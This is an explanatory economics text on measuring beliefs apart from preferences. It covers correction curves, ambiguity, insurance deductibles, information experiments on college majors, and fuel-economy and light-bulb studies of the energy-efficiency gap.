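In the experiment, 93 students saw graphs of real share prices from the Amsterdam exchange for the first half of an unnamed year. They reported how likely the price on 31 December was to fall in a marked band. According to the *Experimental Instructions*, students answered 100 such questions, followed by 20 about the roll of two ten-sided dice, such as whether the number would be between 1 and 25. Each student's dice reports were used to draw a *correction curve*, which matches every known chance to the report the student makes for it.

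In *Extracting Knowledge Using Decision Principles*, a lecture on the experiment, Wakker, Offerman and colleagues (2009) describe Participant 25, who reported a 75% probability for a range of the stock price of CSM, a sugar and bakery ingredients company. The same participant reported 75% for a dice event with a 70% chance, so the corrected belief about CSM is 70%.

A report can also fall between two points on the curve. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, used an early version of the method in which people chose among gambles instead of reporting on dice. One student's choices amounted to reports of 62.5% for a known chance of 60% and 77.5% for a known chance of 70%. A report of 70% is halfway between those two reports, so Sonnemans and Offerman inferred a belief of 65%.

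Both of these people reported probabilities further from 50% than their beliefs. The Florida correction, which is based on the attitudes of a whole group, would have moved their reports even further from 50%. But estimating a separate curve for each person takes many extra questions, in the same format and for the same stakes, whereas Andersen and colleagues can measure attitudes to risk with different tasks, or even with different people from the same population.

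The corrections are sometimes too small to be worth making. In the 2001 experiment, where each question paid at most a little over half a dollar, the average report was 60.8% and the average corrected belief was 60.3%. In the 2009 experiment, students' reports needed less correction when the researchers paid a small sum for every question than when they paid up to €20 for a single one.

### Unknown odds are not like dice

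Both methods assume that people who have to guess an event's odds will treat it like a dice roll with those odds. Daniel Ellsberg challenged this in 1961 with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. Beliefs alone can't explain this, because anyone who thinks red is less than 50% likely in the second urn must think black is more than 50% likely. These people dislike the lack of known odds, which economists call *ambiguity*.

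Offerman and colleagues could check for such effects because they had asked about two neighbouring price bands and about both bands together. The chances of the two bands should add up to the chance of the combined one. The students' reports often did not add up, and the correction curve removed less than half of the discrepancy. Wakker and colleagues conclude that the beliefs themselves break the laws of probability. They also give an example in which someone who thinks an event 75% likely reports only 52% because its odds are unknown, and the curve raises this to 62%. Their lecture leaves open whether the 62% is a belief or a mixture of belief and dislike of ambiguity.

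Sometimes an analyst can separate the two by assuming that the underlying beliefs do add up. Suppose Ann thinks a share price has a 20% chance of falling, 30% of staying put and 50% of rising. She doesn't trust her own judgement, so she would swap a bet on any of these events, or on any pair of them, for a wheel whose chance of winning is 10% plus 0.6 times her belief:

| Bet | Ann's belief | Equivalent chance on the wheel |
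|---|---|---|
| Falls | 20% | 22% |
| Stays put | 30% | 28% |
| Rises | 50% | 40% |
| Falls or stays put | 50% | 40% |
| Falls or rises | 70% | 52% |
| Stays put or rises | 80% | 58% |

The analyst sees only the last column, in which the single events total 90% and the pairs 150%. Ann's beliefs must total 100% for the single events and 200% for the pairs. Moving from single events to pairs therefore adds 100 points of belief and 60 points on the wheel, which gives the factor of 0.6. Belief accounts for 60 of the 90 points in the first total, and the other 30 are the fixed 10 points for each of the three bets. The analyst can recover Ann's belief of 20% from the 22% by subtracting 10 points and dividing by 0.6.

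In 2018, Aurélien Baillon, Peter Wakker and colleagues published a method that uses such totals to measure attitudes to ambiguity without knowing anyone's beliefs. It requires the person to have the same attitude to all the events, so it works best for events of one kind. Mohammed Abdellaoui and colleagues found in 2011 that people's attitudes differ from one source of uncertainty to another.

People may also like betting on some things for reasons unrelated to the odds. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli compared bets on people's own performance with bets on known odds. They found that people overstated their beliefs about themselves by 18% because they preferred an outcome they could control. Such motives accounted for at least 68% of what would normally count as overconfidence. Measuring utility with dice lotteries can't correct for this preference,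 because people have no control over the roll.

### Do people believe the stated odds?

Whitmeyer (2025), in *Calibrating the Subjective*, questions the first step by asking why people in a laboratory should act on the odds the experimenter gives them, since de Finetti held that the only probabilities were those implied by a person's own bets.

Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that anyone who follows expected utility and refuses a 50:50 bet to win $110 or lose $100, at every level of wealth, must also refuse a 50:50 bet to lose $1,000 or win any sum, however large. Whitmeyer proves that if beliefs are subjective, refusing the small bet implies much less. The person must refuse another bet on the same event only if it risks at least as large a loss and offers no higher ratio of gain to loss. For example, a risk-neutral person who thinks the chance of winning is 47% expects to lose $1.30 on the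 small bet and refuses it, but expects to gain $34 on a bet to win $1,200 or lose $1,000 and accepts it.

If people distrust stated odds in this way, a refused lottery can reflect pessimism as well as dislike of risk, and the analyst again faces two unknowns. The analyst can test for pessimism by offering the same bet on heads and on tails. Someone who thinks heads is only 47% likely must think tails is 53% likely, and should accept the bet on tails. A person who refuses both bets either dislikes the risk or expects to be unlucky whichever side they back, and the second explanation seems implausible for a coin toss.

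### Stakes in the event

As with Ruth and the roulette wheel, lotteries with known odds cannot reveal that money is worth more in one state than in another. The downhearted Mr. Smith is risk-neutral and has no stake in the dice, so he would report every dice chance correctly. His correction curve would therefore leave his inflated estimate of his wife's chances unchanged.

The Florida experiment has the same weakness. The researchers posted the cheques for the election bets six days after the vote, when the result was known. A student who expected to enjoy money more under a Democratic president would have overstated the chance of a Democratic win, and the 45 lottery choices would not have revealed this.

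### Insurance with no stated odds

Outside the laboratory, people are rarely told the odds. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, studied 4,170 American households that had bought both car and home insurance from the same company. Each household had chosen a *deductible*, the part of a loss that the customer pays, for car collisions, for other damage to the car and for the home. The researchers estimated each household's chance of making a claim from more than a million yearly records for each type of insurance. The average chance was about 7% a year for collisions, 2% for other damage to the car and 8% for the home.

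They then asked how much of the households' caution came from the shape of their utility and how much from acting as if claims were more likely than they are. They could separate the two because the households chose from more than two deductibles. Suppose a household with a 5% chance of a claim will pay $50 to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500. It may be risk-neutral and act as if the chance were 10%, or it may use the correct 5% and dislike risk. In the first case it would pay another $25 to cut the deductible from $500 to $250. In the second it would pay only $18.61, because to a household that dislikes risk, losing $500 is less than half as bad as losing $1,000.

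Most of the households' caution came from overweighting the chance of a claim. They acted as if a 2% chance were 8%, a 5% chance 11% and a 10% chance 16%. If the researchers had not allowed for this distortion, they would have estimated risk aversion to be twenty times greater.

A household that treats a 2% chance of a claim as 8% may believe the chance is 8%, or it may know the chance is 2% and give it extra weight. Barseghyan and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish these two explanations. Both predict the same deductible choice, but telling households the true claim rate would help only those with a mistaken belief.

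A companion paper, *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013), proposes a test that uses two possible losses. In the standard theory of probability weighting, the weight of a loss depends on its rank. If two losses each have a 5% chance, the larger gets a weight of 11%, and the smaller gets only the remaining 4% of the 15% weight on having either loss. When a household raises the lower of two deductibles, it therefore gives the added loss a weight of 4% until the deductibles are equal and 11% after that, so such households should tend to choose equal deductibles. A household that mistakenly believes each chance is 11% has no reason to match them.

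In simulations of 5,000 households, the correlation between the two deductibles was 0.70 with probability weighting and 0.05 with mistaken beliefs. Researchers would still have to find the pattern in real choices, and it appears only if households consider their policies together. The main study assumed that households choose each deductible separately. If they do, each choice involves only one loss, and the two explanations again predict the same behaviour.

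## College majors: changing beliefs with information

To find out which of the insured households were misinformed, researchers could tell each one its true chance of a claim and let it choose again. Only the misinformed households would have a reason to change their deductibles. Economists call this an *information provision experiment*. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021) explain in *Designing Information Provision Experiments* that researchers can change what people believe about graduates' earnings or a coming recession, even though they can't change the earnings or the recession. Researchers have run such experiments with students, voters, firms, and buyers of cars and light bulbs.

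### Pay and taste

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much pay matters to students choosing a major. Priya expects economics to pay her twice as much as humanities, and says she is four times as likely to major in it. Ben expects the same pay from both and thinks he is equally likely to choose either. Comparing the two students, the researcher would conclude that doubling a major's expected pay quadruples the odds of choosing it.

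But Priya may expect economics to pay well because she enjoys it. Students who like a subject may expect to be good at it, or may have heard more about its successful graduates. The comparison then counts some of the effect of taste as an effect of pay. Suppose Priya sees what graduates really earn and decides that the two subjects would pay her the same. If her odds fall only from 4 to 1 to about 2.8 to 1, then doubling the expected pay multiplies her odds by about 1.4, and the rest of her preference for economics has nothing to do with pay.

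Matthew Wiswall and Basit Zafar ran this experiment on undergraduates at New York University in 2010. Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, a study that a journal published in 2015, write a student's choice between a major k and humanities, h, as

ln(π_k / π_h) = b × ln(w_k / w_h) + (γ_k − γ_h) + ε

Here π is the student's stated chance of graduating in a subject, w is the pay the student expects from it at age 30, γ is the student's taste for it, and ε covers everything else. The number b measures how strongly choices respond to expected pay. (The full model adds other beliefs, such as the student's opinion of their own ability.)

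With only one set of answers, b and the tastes are not identified. A rival analyst could claim that pay means nothing to any student, set b to zero, and explain each student's answer by a taste of exactly the right size. No answer would contradict this. But if the students answer again after seeing new information, and their tastes have stayed the same, the tastes cancel when the researcher subtracts the first equation from the second:

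change in ln(π_k / π_h) = b × change in ln(w_k / w_h) + change in ε

The researcher needs no assumption about how tastes vary between students or how they relate to expected pay.

### What the students believed

Wiswall and Zafar analysed the answers of 488 students, who each received $30 for a 90-minute online survey. The survey grouped majors into business and economics, engineering and computer science, humanities and other social sciences, and natural sciences and mathematics, and added a fifth option, leaving college without a degree. Students estimated what the average American in each group earned at 30, what they would earn themselves, and how likely they were to end up in that group. They then saw the true average earnings and rates of full-time work, and answered the questions about themselves again.

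The students had been badly informed, although their test scores were far above the national average. On average they overestimated the pay of women with business or economics degrees by 31%, and that of men by 17%. One student in ten overestimated the pay of female engineers by at least a third, and one in ten underestimated it by almost half or more.

The figures only slightly changed what students expected to earn themselves. A student who had underestimated the average pay in a subject by 10% raised their own expected pay by about 0.8%. This is reasonable, since a national average is a weak guide to what a student from a selective university will earn. Larger errors still produced noticeable changes. Expected pay fell by 12% on average for business and economics, and rose by 33% for leaving without a degree.

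### How much pay matters

The table gives the estimates of b. A value of 1 would mean that a 1% rise in a subject's expected pay, relative to humanities, goes with a 1% rise in the odds of choosing it over humanities.

| | Comparing different students | Comparing each student before and after | Before and after, without revisions above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 1.61 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
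| First- and second-years | 1.64 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

Pay appears about ten times as important when comparing different students as when comparing the same student before and after receiving information. The gap suggests that students expect higher pay in the subjects they like. The same-student estimate of 0.15 is too imprecise to rule out that pay has no effect, but the difference between the two methods is much too large to be due to chance.

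Younger students respond more, probably because they can still change majors easily. The "taste" term, γ, therefore includes the difficulty of switching as well as taste. A third-year who has passed five chemistry courses may stick with chemistry whether or not she enjoys it. γ also includes any belief that the survey left out and the information didn't change, such as how dull an accountant's day is. Differencing removes all of these from the estimate of b, but it doesn't separate the student's values from the rest of γ.

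Wiswall and Zafar also estimated a fuller model that includes expected pay at several ages, the student's uncertainty about it, ability, working hours and marriage. In this model, a 1% rise in expected pay at every age raises the chance of choosing a major by only about 0.04% to 0.06%. Estimates from the students' first answers alone put the rise at 0.3% to 0.5%. Tastes explain most of the choices. But the small effect of pay depends partly on the shape of the utility function. In the fitted model, students are strongly risk-averse, and if Wiswall and Zafar instead assume that students are risk-neutral, the response rises to between 0.5% and 1.1%.

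### What has to stay the same

The method needs an exclusion restriction, meaning that the information must affect students' choices only by changing the beliefs in the equation. This is hard to achieve. In Wiswall and Zafar's data, students also raised their opinion of their own ability after seeing the pay figures, by 11 places out of 100 in engineering and 6 in business, and changed their minds about what their future spouses would earn.

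The fuller model includes ability and spouses' earnings, so changes in beliefs about them don't bias its estimates. But the information may also have changed beliefs that nobody asked about. A student who learns that engineers earn more than she thought may conclude that the work must be unpleasant, and the estimate of how much she values pay will then be too low. If she concludes that engineers enjoy high status, the estimate will be too high.

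The averages suggest that something besides pay affected students' choices. Students lowered their expected pay in business and engineering and slightly raised it in humanities, yet they became more likely to choose business or engineering and less likely to choose humanities. They may have been reacting to the figures on full-time work, or to their new confidence in their ability. Wiswall and Zafar allow for a separate shift in each major that is common to all students, so this movement does not enter b directly. But the unknown cause would still distort the estimate if it affected some students more than others and those students also revised their pay beliefs differently. Under the fuller model, 22% of students shifted towards majors where their own revised beliefs gave them worse prospects.

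Tastes also have to stay fixed during the survey. This is more plausible here than in studies that question students months apart, because only minutes separated the two sets of answers. Still, someone who has just read a page of salary figures may give pay more weight than usual. If tastes could change along with beliefs, the rival analyst could explain every revised answer by a change in tastes.

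Finally, the researchers observed intentions, not choices, and had to assume that the two agree. Almost two years later, they invited 365 of the students to a second survey, and 115 replied. Of these, 18 had changed their most likely major during the first survey, and 14 of the 18 were now in the new one. About 90% of those who replied were in the major they had named as most likely after seeing the information. This supports the use of stated intentions, though the students who replied may have been the more settled ones. The follow-up is weaker evidence that the information had a lasting effect, because there was no uninformed group for comparison and students might have learned the same facts elsewhere.

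### Checks

Haaland and colleagues recommend asking about beliefs before and after giving people the information. The first answers show whether each person overestimated or underestimated graduates' pay, and so whether the information should lower or raise their estimate. If the people who were most wrong also change their behaviour most, the cause is more likely to be the new belief than the mere mention of the topic. The second answers show whether people believed the information.

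Wiswall and Zafar could make a similar comparison because they first showed each student only part of the information. Figures for specific majors changed students' expectations of their own pay, while general figures had a smaller effect that might have been due to chance. Students seem to have responded to the content of the figures, although the difference between the two effects could also be due to chance.

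A control group that answers twice without seeing any information in between shows how much answers change on their own. Wiswall and Zafar later recruited 115 other students as a control group, and calculated that careless or inconsistent answers would shrink their estimates by less than 2%.

It is harder to rule out *experimenter demand*, where participants give the answers they think the researcher wants. Asking the same question before and after the information makes the researcher's purpose easier to guess. It could also hide real changes in belief, if people repeat their first answer to seem consistent. The studies that Haaland and colleagues cite found little sign that asking beforehand distorts the results, but they concerned recessions and political attitudes. Wiswall and Zafar argue that their students had no reason to please anyone, because the survey was anonymous and online. Their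 control group can't test this, since it saw no information to react to.

To measure the problem directly, Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth proposed in 2018 telling some participants outright which answer the researchers hope for. If even this hardly changes the answers, a vague suspicion about the researchers' aims is unlikely to have changed them much. Researchers can also ask again some weeks later, in a survey that participants don't recognise as part of the same study.

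### Whose response is it?

An estimate such as 0.15 is an average that weights students unequally. Suppose Amy raises her expected pay in economics by 10% and Carl raises his by 30%. Amy's stated chance of majoring in economics rises by 4 points and Carl's by 3. Each 10% rise in expected pay therefore raised Amy's chance by 4 points and Carl's by 1, an average of 2.5. But a standard regression fits a line through the two cases. Carl raised his expected pay more than Amy did, but his chance rose less, so the line slopes downwards and the regression estimates that each extra 10% of pay *lowers* the chance by half a point.

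In effect, the regression gives Carl a weight of 1.5 and Amy a weight of −0.5. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (Balla-Elliott, 2023, revised 2025) shows that before-and-after studies generally give a negative weight to anyone who revises their beliefs in the same direction as the average person, but by less.

His remedy is to use people whose beliefs didn't change. If Dina's expected pay and stated chance both stay the same, then being asked twice has no effect of its own, and the researcher can compare Amy and Carl with her separately before averaging. Without anyone like Dina, the data can't identify the responses to pay, because they fit different effects of being asked twice equally well. If being asked twice raised everyone's chance by 2 points, then Amy's response to 10% more pay is 2 points and Carl's is a third of a point. If it raised everyone's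 chance by 4 points, then Amy didn't respond to pay and Carl disliked it.

Balla-Elliott applied this method to Wiswall and Zafar's first- and second-year students, leaving out the largest revisions. The estimated response was 0.32 with the standard method and 0.87 with equal weights. (Wiswall and Zafar's own estimate for this group is the 0.39 in the table.) In five of the six published experiments he re-examined, equal weights gave a larger effect than the standard method. He suggests that people who care most about a question have already looked into it, so they learn little from the experiment. For example, a student who would choose a major largely for the money has probably already checked what it pays.

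If this is right, comparing different students still exaggerates the importance of pay, but by a factor of about two instead of four for this group. The new estimate is less certain than the old one, with a standard error of 0.33, and it falls to 0.58 if each comparison draws on a wider range of students. It also relies heavily on students who revised their beliefs only slightly, and dividing by a small revision magnifies any error in that revision. Some students who seem very responsive may have under-reported how much their beliefs changed.

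### When some beliefs rise and others fall

Most information experiments compare people who receive information with people who don't. Researchers divide the groups' difference in behaviour by their difference in beliefs, using the random assignment as an instrumental variable. The estimate is unreliable if the information raises some people's beliefs and lowers others'.

Suppose that economics graduates earn $60,000, but half the students think they earn $50,000 and the other half think $80,000. Expecting an extra $10,000 makes the underestimators 3 percentage points more likely to choose economics and the overestimators 1 point more likely. Students who see the true figure believe it. The underestimators' chance of choosing economics then rises by 3 points and the overestimators' falls by 2, an average rise of half a point. The average belief falls by $5,000. A researcher who divides the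 average change in choice by the average change in belief would estimate that expecting an extra $10,000 makes students 1 point less likely to choose economics, even though it makes every student more likely to choose it.

The researcher can avoid this by asking for beliefs beforehand, and then using either the direction in which each student should move or the size of the student's error:

| How the researcher uses the information | Weight on underestimators | Weight on overestimators | Estimated effect of $10,000 |
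|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the direction of each student's error | −1 | 2 | −1 point |
| Uses the direction of the error | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.7 points |
| Uses the size of the error | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1.4 points |
| Counts all students equally | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 points |

Vilfort and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, work out these weights for the methods economists commonly use. They warn against one that combines the plain comparison with an adjustment for prior beliefs. That method fits a line to predict how far each person's belief will move, and anyone whose belief moves in the opposite direction gets a negative weight.

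Vilfort and Zhang tested the methods on an experiment in which some firms learned that professional forecasters expected the economy to grow by 4%. When they replaced the popular method with ones that rule out negative weights, the estimated effects of growth expectations on prices, employment and advertising fell to between one third and two thirds of their previous size. The effect on advertising was no longer distinguishable from zero. They can't prove that negative weights caused the difference, but estimates are similar within each group of methods, those that allow negative weights and those that rule them out.

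Balla-Elliott re-estimated the effect on employment in the same experiment. He got 0.47 with a method that gives more weight to firms that revised more, and 1.79 with equal weights. To weight firms equally in a design like this, a researcher has to guess how far the uninformed firms would have revised if they had seen the forecast. Balla-Elliott based his guess on how unsure each firm was beforehand, assuming that all firms find the forecast equally trustworthy.

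A researcher can avoid the guess by informing everyone and varying what they hear. Sonja Settele told some Americans that women earn 74% of what men earn and others that they earn 94%, both accurate estimates. If people find the two figures equally credible, everyone should end up with a higher belief after hearing 94% than after hearing 74%, so no weights are negative. Vilfort and Zhang point out that this design measures the effect of hearing one figure instead of another, which is less useful to someone deciding whether to publish any figure at all.

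The right weights also depend on the purpose. A university that wants to know what will happen if it publishes graduates' earnings should give more weight to students who revise their beliefs more, because the figures will affect them more. A researcher who wants to know how much students value pay should count everyone equally. Neither can learn anything from students who already knew graduates' earnings, because seeing the figures doesn't change their beliefs.

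## Cars and light bulbs: misinformed buyers or hidden preferences

Information experiments also bear on what governments should require people to buy. Many people pass up cars, light bulbs and insulation that seem likely to repay their extra cost. Economists call the difference between the energy efficiency people buy and the level that would minimise their total spending the *energy-efficiency gap*. Estimates usually come from engineers, who compare the extra price of an efficient product with the value of the energy it should save. A rule requiring more efficient products can save buyers money if they are making a mistake, but it makes them worse off if they know of some drawback that the engineers left out.

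### Two buyers who make the same choice

Suppose an efficient car costs $1,000 more than an ordinary one and will save its owner $1,500 in fuel, in today's money. Maya turns it down because she believes it will save her only $700. Leo knows it will save him $1,500, but he would pay $800 to avoid its sluggish engine. Both act as if the efficient car would leave them $300 worse off, so it would take a rebate of more than $300 to persuade either of them.

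Suppose the government requires every new car to be efficient. Maya pays $1,000 and saves $1,500, so she gains $500. Leo saves the same money but has to put up with the engine, so he loses $300 overall. If all buyers are like one or the other, the rule does more good than harm when over 37.5% of them are like Maya. We can't learn that percentage from sales at different car prices, because Maya and Leo react to every price in the same way.

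The US Environmental Protection Agency accepts this point in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), its analysis of a decision to repeal vehicle standards. The agency says that whether fuel savings make buyers better off depends on why they seemed to undervalue those savings when they bought the car.

### The weight on future fuel costs

In the standard model, a buyer values a car at

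q − P − γ × G

where P is the price, G is the cost of fuel over the car's life in today's money, and q covers everything else the buyer cares about, such as comfort and acceleration. The weight γ is 1 if the buyer counts future fuel costs in full, and 0 if the buyer ignores them.

Maya and Leo compare two cars, so only the differences matter. The efficient car costs $1,000 more and uses $1,500 less fuel. If d is how much more the buyer likes it for other reasons, then choosing it is worth

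1,500γ − 1,000 + d

Both buyers act as if this equals −$300, which is true whenever 1,500γ + d = 700:

| Weight on fuel costs (γ) | Liking for the efficient car, apart from money (d) |
|---|---|
| 0.47 | $0 |
| 0.60 | −$200 |
| 0.80 | −$500 |
| 1.00 | −$800 |

The top row describes Maya and the bottom row describes Leo. An analyst who leaves engine performance out of the model sets d to zero and concludes that Leo ignores more than half of his fuel bill.

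Even if the analyst could measure d, a weight of 0.47 could have several causes. Maya has this weight because she thinks the savings are 47% of their true size. Another buyer might have the same weight because he read the correct figure but gave it little thought, or because he knew the figure but cared much less about next year's money than this year's.

Car buyers could quite plausibly be mistaken about fuel savings, because miles per gallon is a confusing measure. In 2008 Richard Larrick and Jack Soll described the "MPG illusion". Over 10,000 miles, replacing a car that does 15 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 167 gallons, while going from 30 to 40 saves only 83, though the second improvement looks bigger. People who judge by miles per gallon will underestimate the savings among inefficient cars and overestimate them among efficient ones.

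Inattention can also be sensible. Someone choosing between two similar cars might need an evening to work out that one would save $60 in fuel, and might reasonably prefer to do something else with the evening. Economists call this *rational inattention*.

### What car prices reveal

Changes in the price of gasoline can distinguish Maya from Leo. Suppose gasoline becomes 20% more expensive, so the efficient car now saves $1,800. Leo will pay $300 more for it, because his dislike of the engine hasn't changed. Maya's estimate rises from $700 to $840, so she will pay only $140 more. Leo's response implies a weight of 1, and Maya's implies 0.47.

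Economists apply this idea on a large scale by tracking the prices of particular car models over time. When gasoline prices rise, cars that use more fuel lose value compared with efficient ones. Suppose the extra lifetime fuel bill for a large SUV, compared with a small car, rises by $2,000. If the SUV's price falls by $1,520 relative to the small car's, the weight buyers put on future fuel costs is 0.76. Any constant like or dislike of a model cancels out, just as students' tastes cancelled when Wiswall and Zafar compared their answers before and after giving them new information.

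Allcott and Wozny (2014), in *Gasoline Prices, Fuel Economy, and the Energy Paradox*, studied 86 million sales at US dealers and wholesale auctions between 1999 and 2008. They found that vehicle prices moved as if buyers would pay only 76 cents more up front to avoid a dollar of future fuel costs. That figure assumes a discount rate of 6% a year, meaning that $1.06 next year is worth the same as $1 now.

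The weight buyers seem to put on future savings depends heavily on the discount rate the analyst picks. Take a buyer who will pay at most $1,360 extra for a car that saves $200 a year for 15 years. Those savings are worth about $2,390 today at a discount rate of 3%, $1,940 at 6% and $1,360 at 12%, so the buyer's weight is 0.57, 0.70 or 1. A buyer with a 12% car loan is not making a mistake by using that rate.

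Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer (2013), in *Are Consumers Myopic?*, set the weight to 1 and solved for the discount rate, instead of choosing a discount rate and solving for the weight. By EPA's summary, they got rates of 1% to 13% for new cars and 6% to 21% for used ones, depending on how strongly they assumed sales respond to price. Buyers who borrow pay interest in a similar range, so the researchers saw little evidence that buyers are short-sighted.

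The analyst must also assume what buyers expect gasoline to cost in future. Suppose the price jumps from $3 to $4 a gallon, and car prices move by the amount that would fit a one-sixth rise in lifetime fuel costs. If buyers expect $4 to last, fuel costs have really risen by a third for them, and their weight is 0.5. If they expect an average of $3.50, their weight is 1. Analysts usually assume that people expect today's price to continue, or that they agree with the oil futures market, where traders fix prices for later delivery. EPA's review of the literature shows how much these choices affect the results. (For Busse and colleagues, EPA converted the discount rates into percentages.)

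| Study | Gasoline price that buyers expect | Share of fuel costs counted, at a 6–7% discount rate | Same, at 10–12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busse and colleagues | Price on the day of sale | 62–100% | 73–117% |
| Busse and colleagues | Futures market | 81–119% | 96–139% |
| Allcott and Wozny | Price on the day of sale | 55% | 65% |
| Allcott and Wozny | Futures market | 76% | 87% |
| Gillingham and colleagues | Price on the day of sale | 18–46% | 23–58% |

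The price studies were meant to test whether buyers have wrong beliefs about fuel costs, but each estimate required an assumption about the gasoline prices buyers expect. A reader who thinks buyers correctly follow the futures market can conclude from the second row that they fully value fuel costs, while one who thinks they expect today's price to last can conclude from the third row that they seriously neglect those costs.

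Other details in the data suggest that at least some buyers are inattentive. Allcott and Wozny found that car prices took up to six months to respond to gasoline prices. A dislike of small engines wouldn't cause such a delay, though some buyers may have waited to see whether the change would last. Buyers also gave fuel costs less weight when they bought older used cars. When expected gasoline prices are based on futures prices, buyers of cars one to three years old counted 93% of fuel costs, while EPA puts the figure for older cars at 26% to 30%. People who buy old cars may know less about fuel, or they may be poorer and pay more to borrow, and the sales records don't show which.

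### A correction to the label

The last row of the table uses a correction to fuel ratings that left the cars themselves unchanged. Hyundai and Kia had overstated the fuel economy of about 1.6 million vehicles sold in the United States. They blamed a procedural error and immediately corrected the figures on websites and dealers' lots. *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases* (Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem, 2021) uses sales from before and after the correction to measure how much buyers care about fuel economy.

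*Car Buyers Seem to Undervalue Fuel Economy*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that prices of the affected models fell by 1.2%, or just under $300, much less than the extra fuel would cost. At a discount rate of 4%, buyers paid 16 to 39 cents more for a car to avoid a dollar of fuel costs. The higher figure means buyers look a little less than three years ahead.

The engines, seats and bodywork were the same before and after the correction, so unmeasured attributes can't explain the result. Bad publicity might have put some people off the two brands, but that would have pushed prices down further and made buyers look more concerned about fuel than they were. A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes buyers believed the label. Suppose some buyers never trusted the old rating, perhaps because owners had complained about it. They would have learned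 little from the correction and had little reason to pay less. An analyst would conclude that they ignored fuel costs, even though they had judged those costs correctly all along.

Hyundai and Kia buyers may also be unusual. EPA notes that people who choose small, efficient cars may care more than others about fuel, but that these cars also appeal to lower-income buyers, who seem to take less of their future fuel costs into account.

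Even a reliable estimate that buyers give fuel costs a weight below 1 would not settle whether a fuel standard helps them, because the standard may also change the rest of the car. EPA describes two studies by Benjamin Leard and colleagues that reach different answers. The 2023 study estimated that buyers count 54% of fuel costs, at a discount rate of 1.3%, but also that they would pay about three times as much for better performance as for a comparable improvement in fuel economy. It calculated that if manufacturers give up some performance to save fuel, buyers end up slightly worse off, even though they had been undervaluing the fuel savings. The 2025 study estimated that buyers count only 22% of fuel costs. At that share, the neglected savings outweigh the higher prices and lost horsepower, and the study found that the standards of 2012 to 2022 made buyers better off. A buyer can be partly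 like Maya and partly like Leo, so the analyst has to measure both parts.

### Telling buyers the truth

If Maya and Leo both saw the true saving and believed it, Maya would buy the efficient car and Leo would still decline. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) applied this test to light bulbs in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, using two randomised experiments. Many people were still buying incandescent bulbs, although compact fluorescent ones used much less electricity. The experiments had 2,620 participants, according to *The Lightbulb Paradox*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL.

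One of the experiments compared each person's choices before and after they received information about energy costs. Suppose Omar would pay $1 extra for an efficient bulb before reading the information and $3 extra afterwards. If the information corrected his beliefs and did nothing else, he had been undervaluing the bulb by $2.

This figure helps in choosing between policies. Suppose an efficient bulb costs $3 more than an ordinary one, and everyone undervalues it by $2. In the last two columns of the table, a subsidy is a transfer from taxpayers to buyers, so it cancels out.

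| Buyer | Extra value of the efficient bulb, once informed | Extra the buyer would pay now | Gain from a $2 subsidy | Gain from banning ordinary bulbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $6 | $4 | $0 | $0 |
| Omar | $4 | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| Vera | −$1 | −$3 | $0 | −$4 |

Anna buys the efficient bulb without a subsidy. Omar doesn't, although it would make him $1 better off, and the subsidy is enough to change his choice. Vera dislikes the light so much that she would choose an ordinary bulb at the same price, even after learning about the electricity savings, and the subsidy doesn't change her choice. A subsidy equal to the size of the mistake therefore makes all three choose as they would if they were informed. A ban has the same effect on choices as a subsidy large enough to make everyone buy the efficient bulb, and it makes Vera $4 worse off.

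Allcott and Taubinsky reached a similar conclusion. They found that imperfect information and inattention were not enough to justify a ban on incandescent bulbs, though moderate subsidies for efficient bulbs may make people better off.

Their method assumes that people's informed choices show what they really value. As in other information experiments, participants may disbelieve the figures or try to please the researcher. The method also tends to count mistakes as tastes. If Vera still refuses the bulb after reading about its electricity use, the analyst attributes her refusal to its light. But she may have skimmed the page, or she may always give too much weight to the purchase price, and the analyst would then underestimate her mistake.

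### When information changes nothing

In *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?*, Allcott and Knittel (2019) ran two experiments that gave new-car shoppers information about fuel economy. The information had no effect on the average fuel economy of the cars they bought. Allcott and Knittel conclude that the US fuel standards in force and proposed at the time were much stricter than could be justified by the kinds of ignorance and inattention they had tried to remedy. Ford, which has to meet the standards, had a part in the work. The Ford-MIT Alliance funded it, and Allcott and Knittel thank a Ford employee for her collaboration.

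The result counts against the idea that most buyers are like Maya. If they were, and they believed the information, many of them would have bought something more efficient. But the result leaves several other possibilities open.

Buyers' mistakes may cancel out on average. Suppose that half of all buyers are like Maya and the other half are like Ian, who drives very little. He believes the efficient car will save him $1,500, when it will really save him only $700. Without information, Ian buys it and Maya doesn't. Information reverses their choices. Average fuel economy stays the same, but Maya is $500 better off and Ian $300. The MPG illusion makes errors in both directions likely, so an average effect of zero doesn't show that buyers were well informed. It does weaken the case for a uniform standard, because requiring everyone to buy the efficient car would undo Ian's gain.

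Some buyers may have *present bias*, which information can't correct. They may know exactly what the fuel will cost, still buy the car with the lower sticker price, and then regret it at every fill-up. A fuel-economy standard might help them. Allcott and Knittel limit their conclusion to the problems their information addressed, so they don't claim to have ruled out present bias.

The information may also arrive too late to matter. It can change which of the available cars people choose, but manufacturers decided years earlier which cars to offer. EPA suggests that manufacturers may concentrate on features buyers have consistently asked for, such as acceleration, and be slow to notice growing interest in fuel economy.

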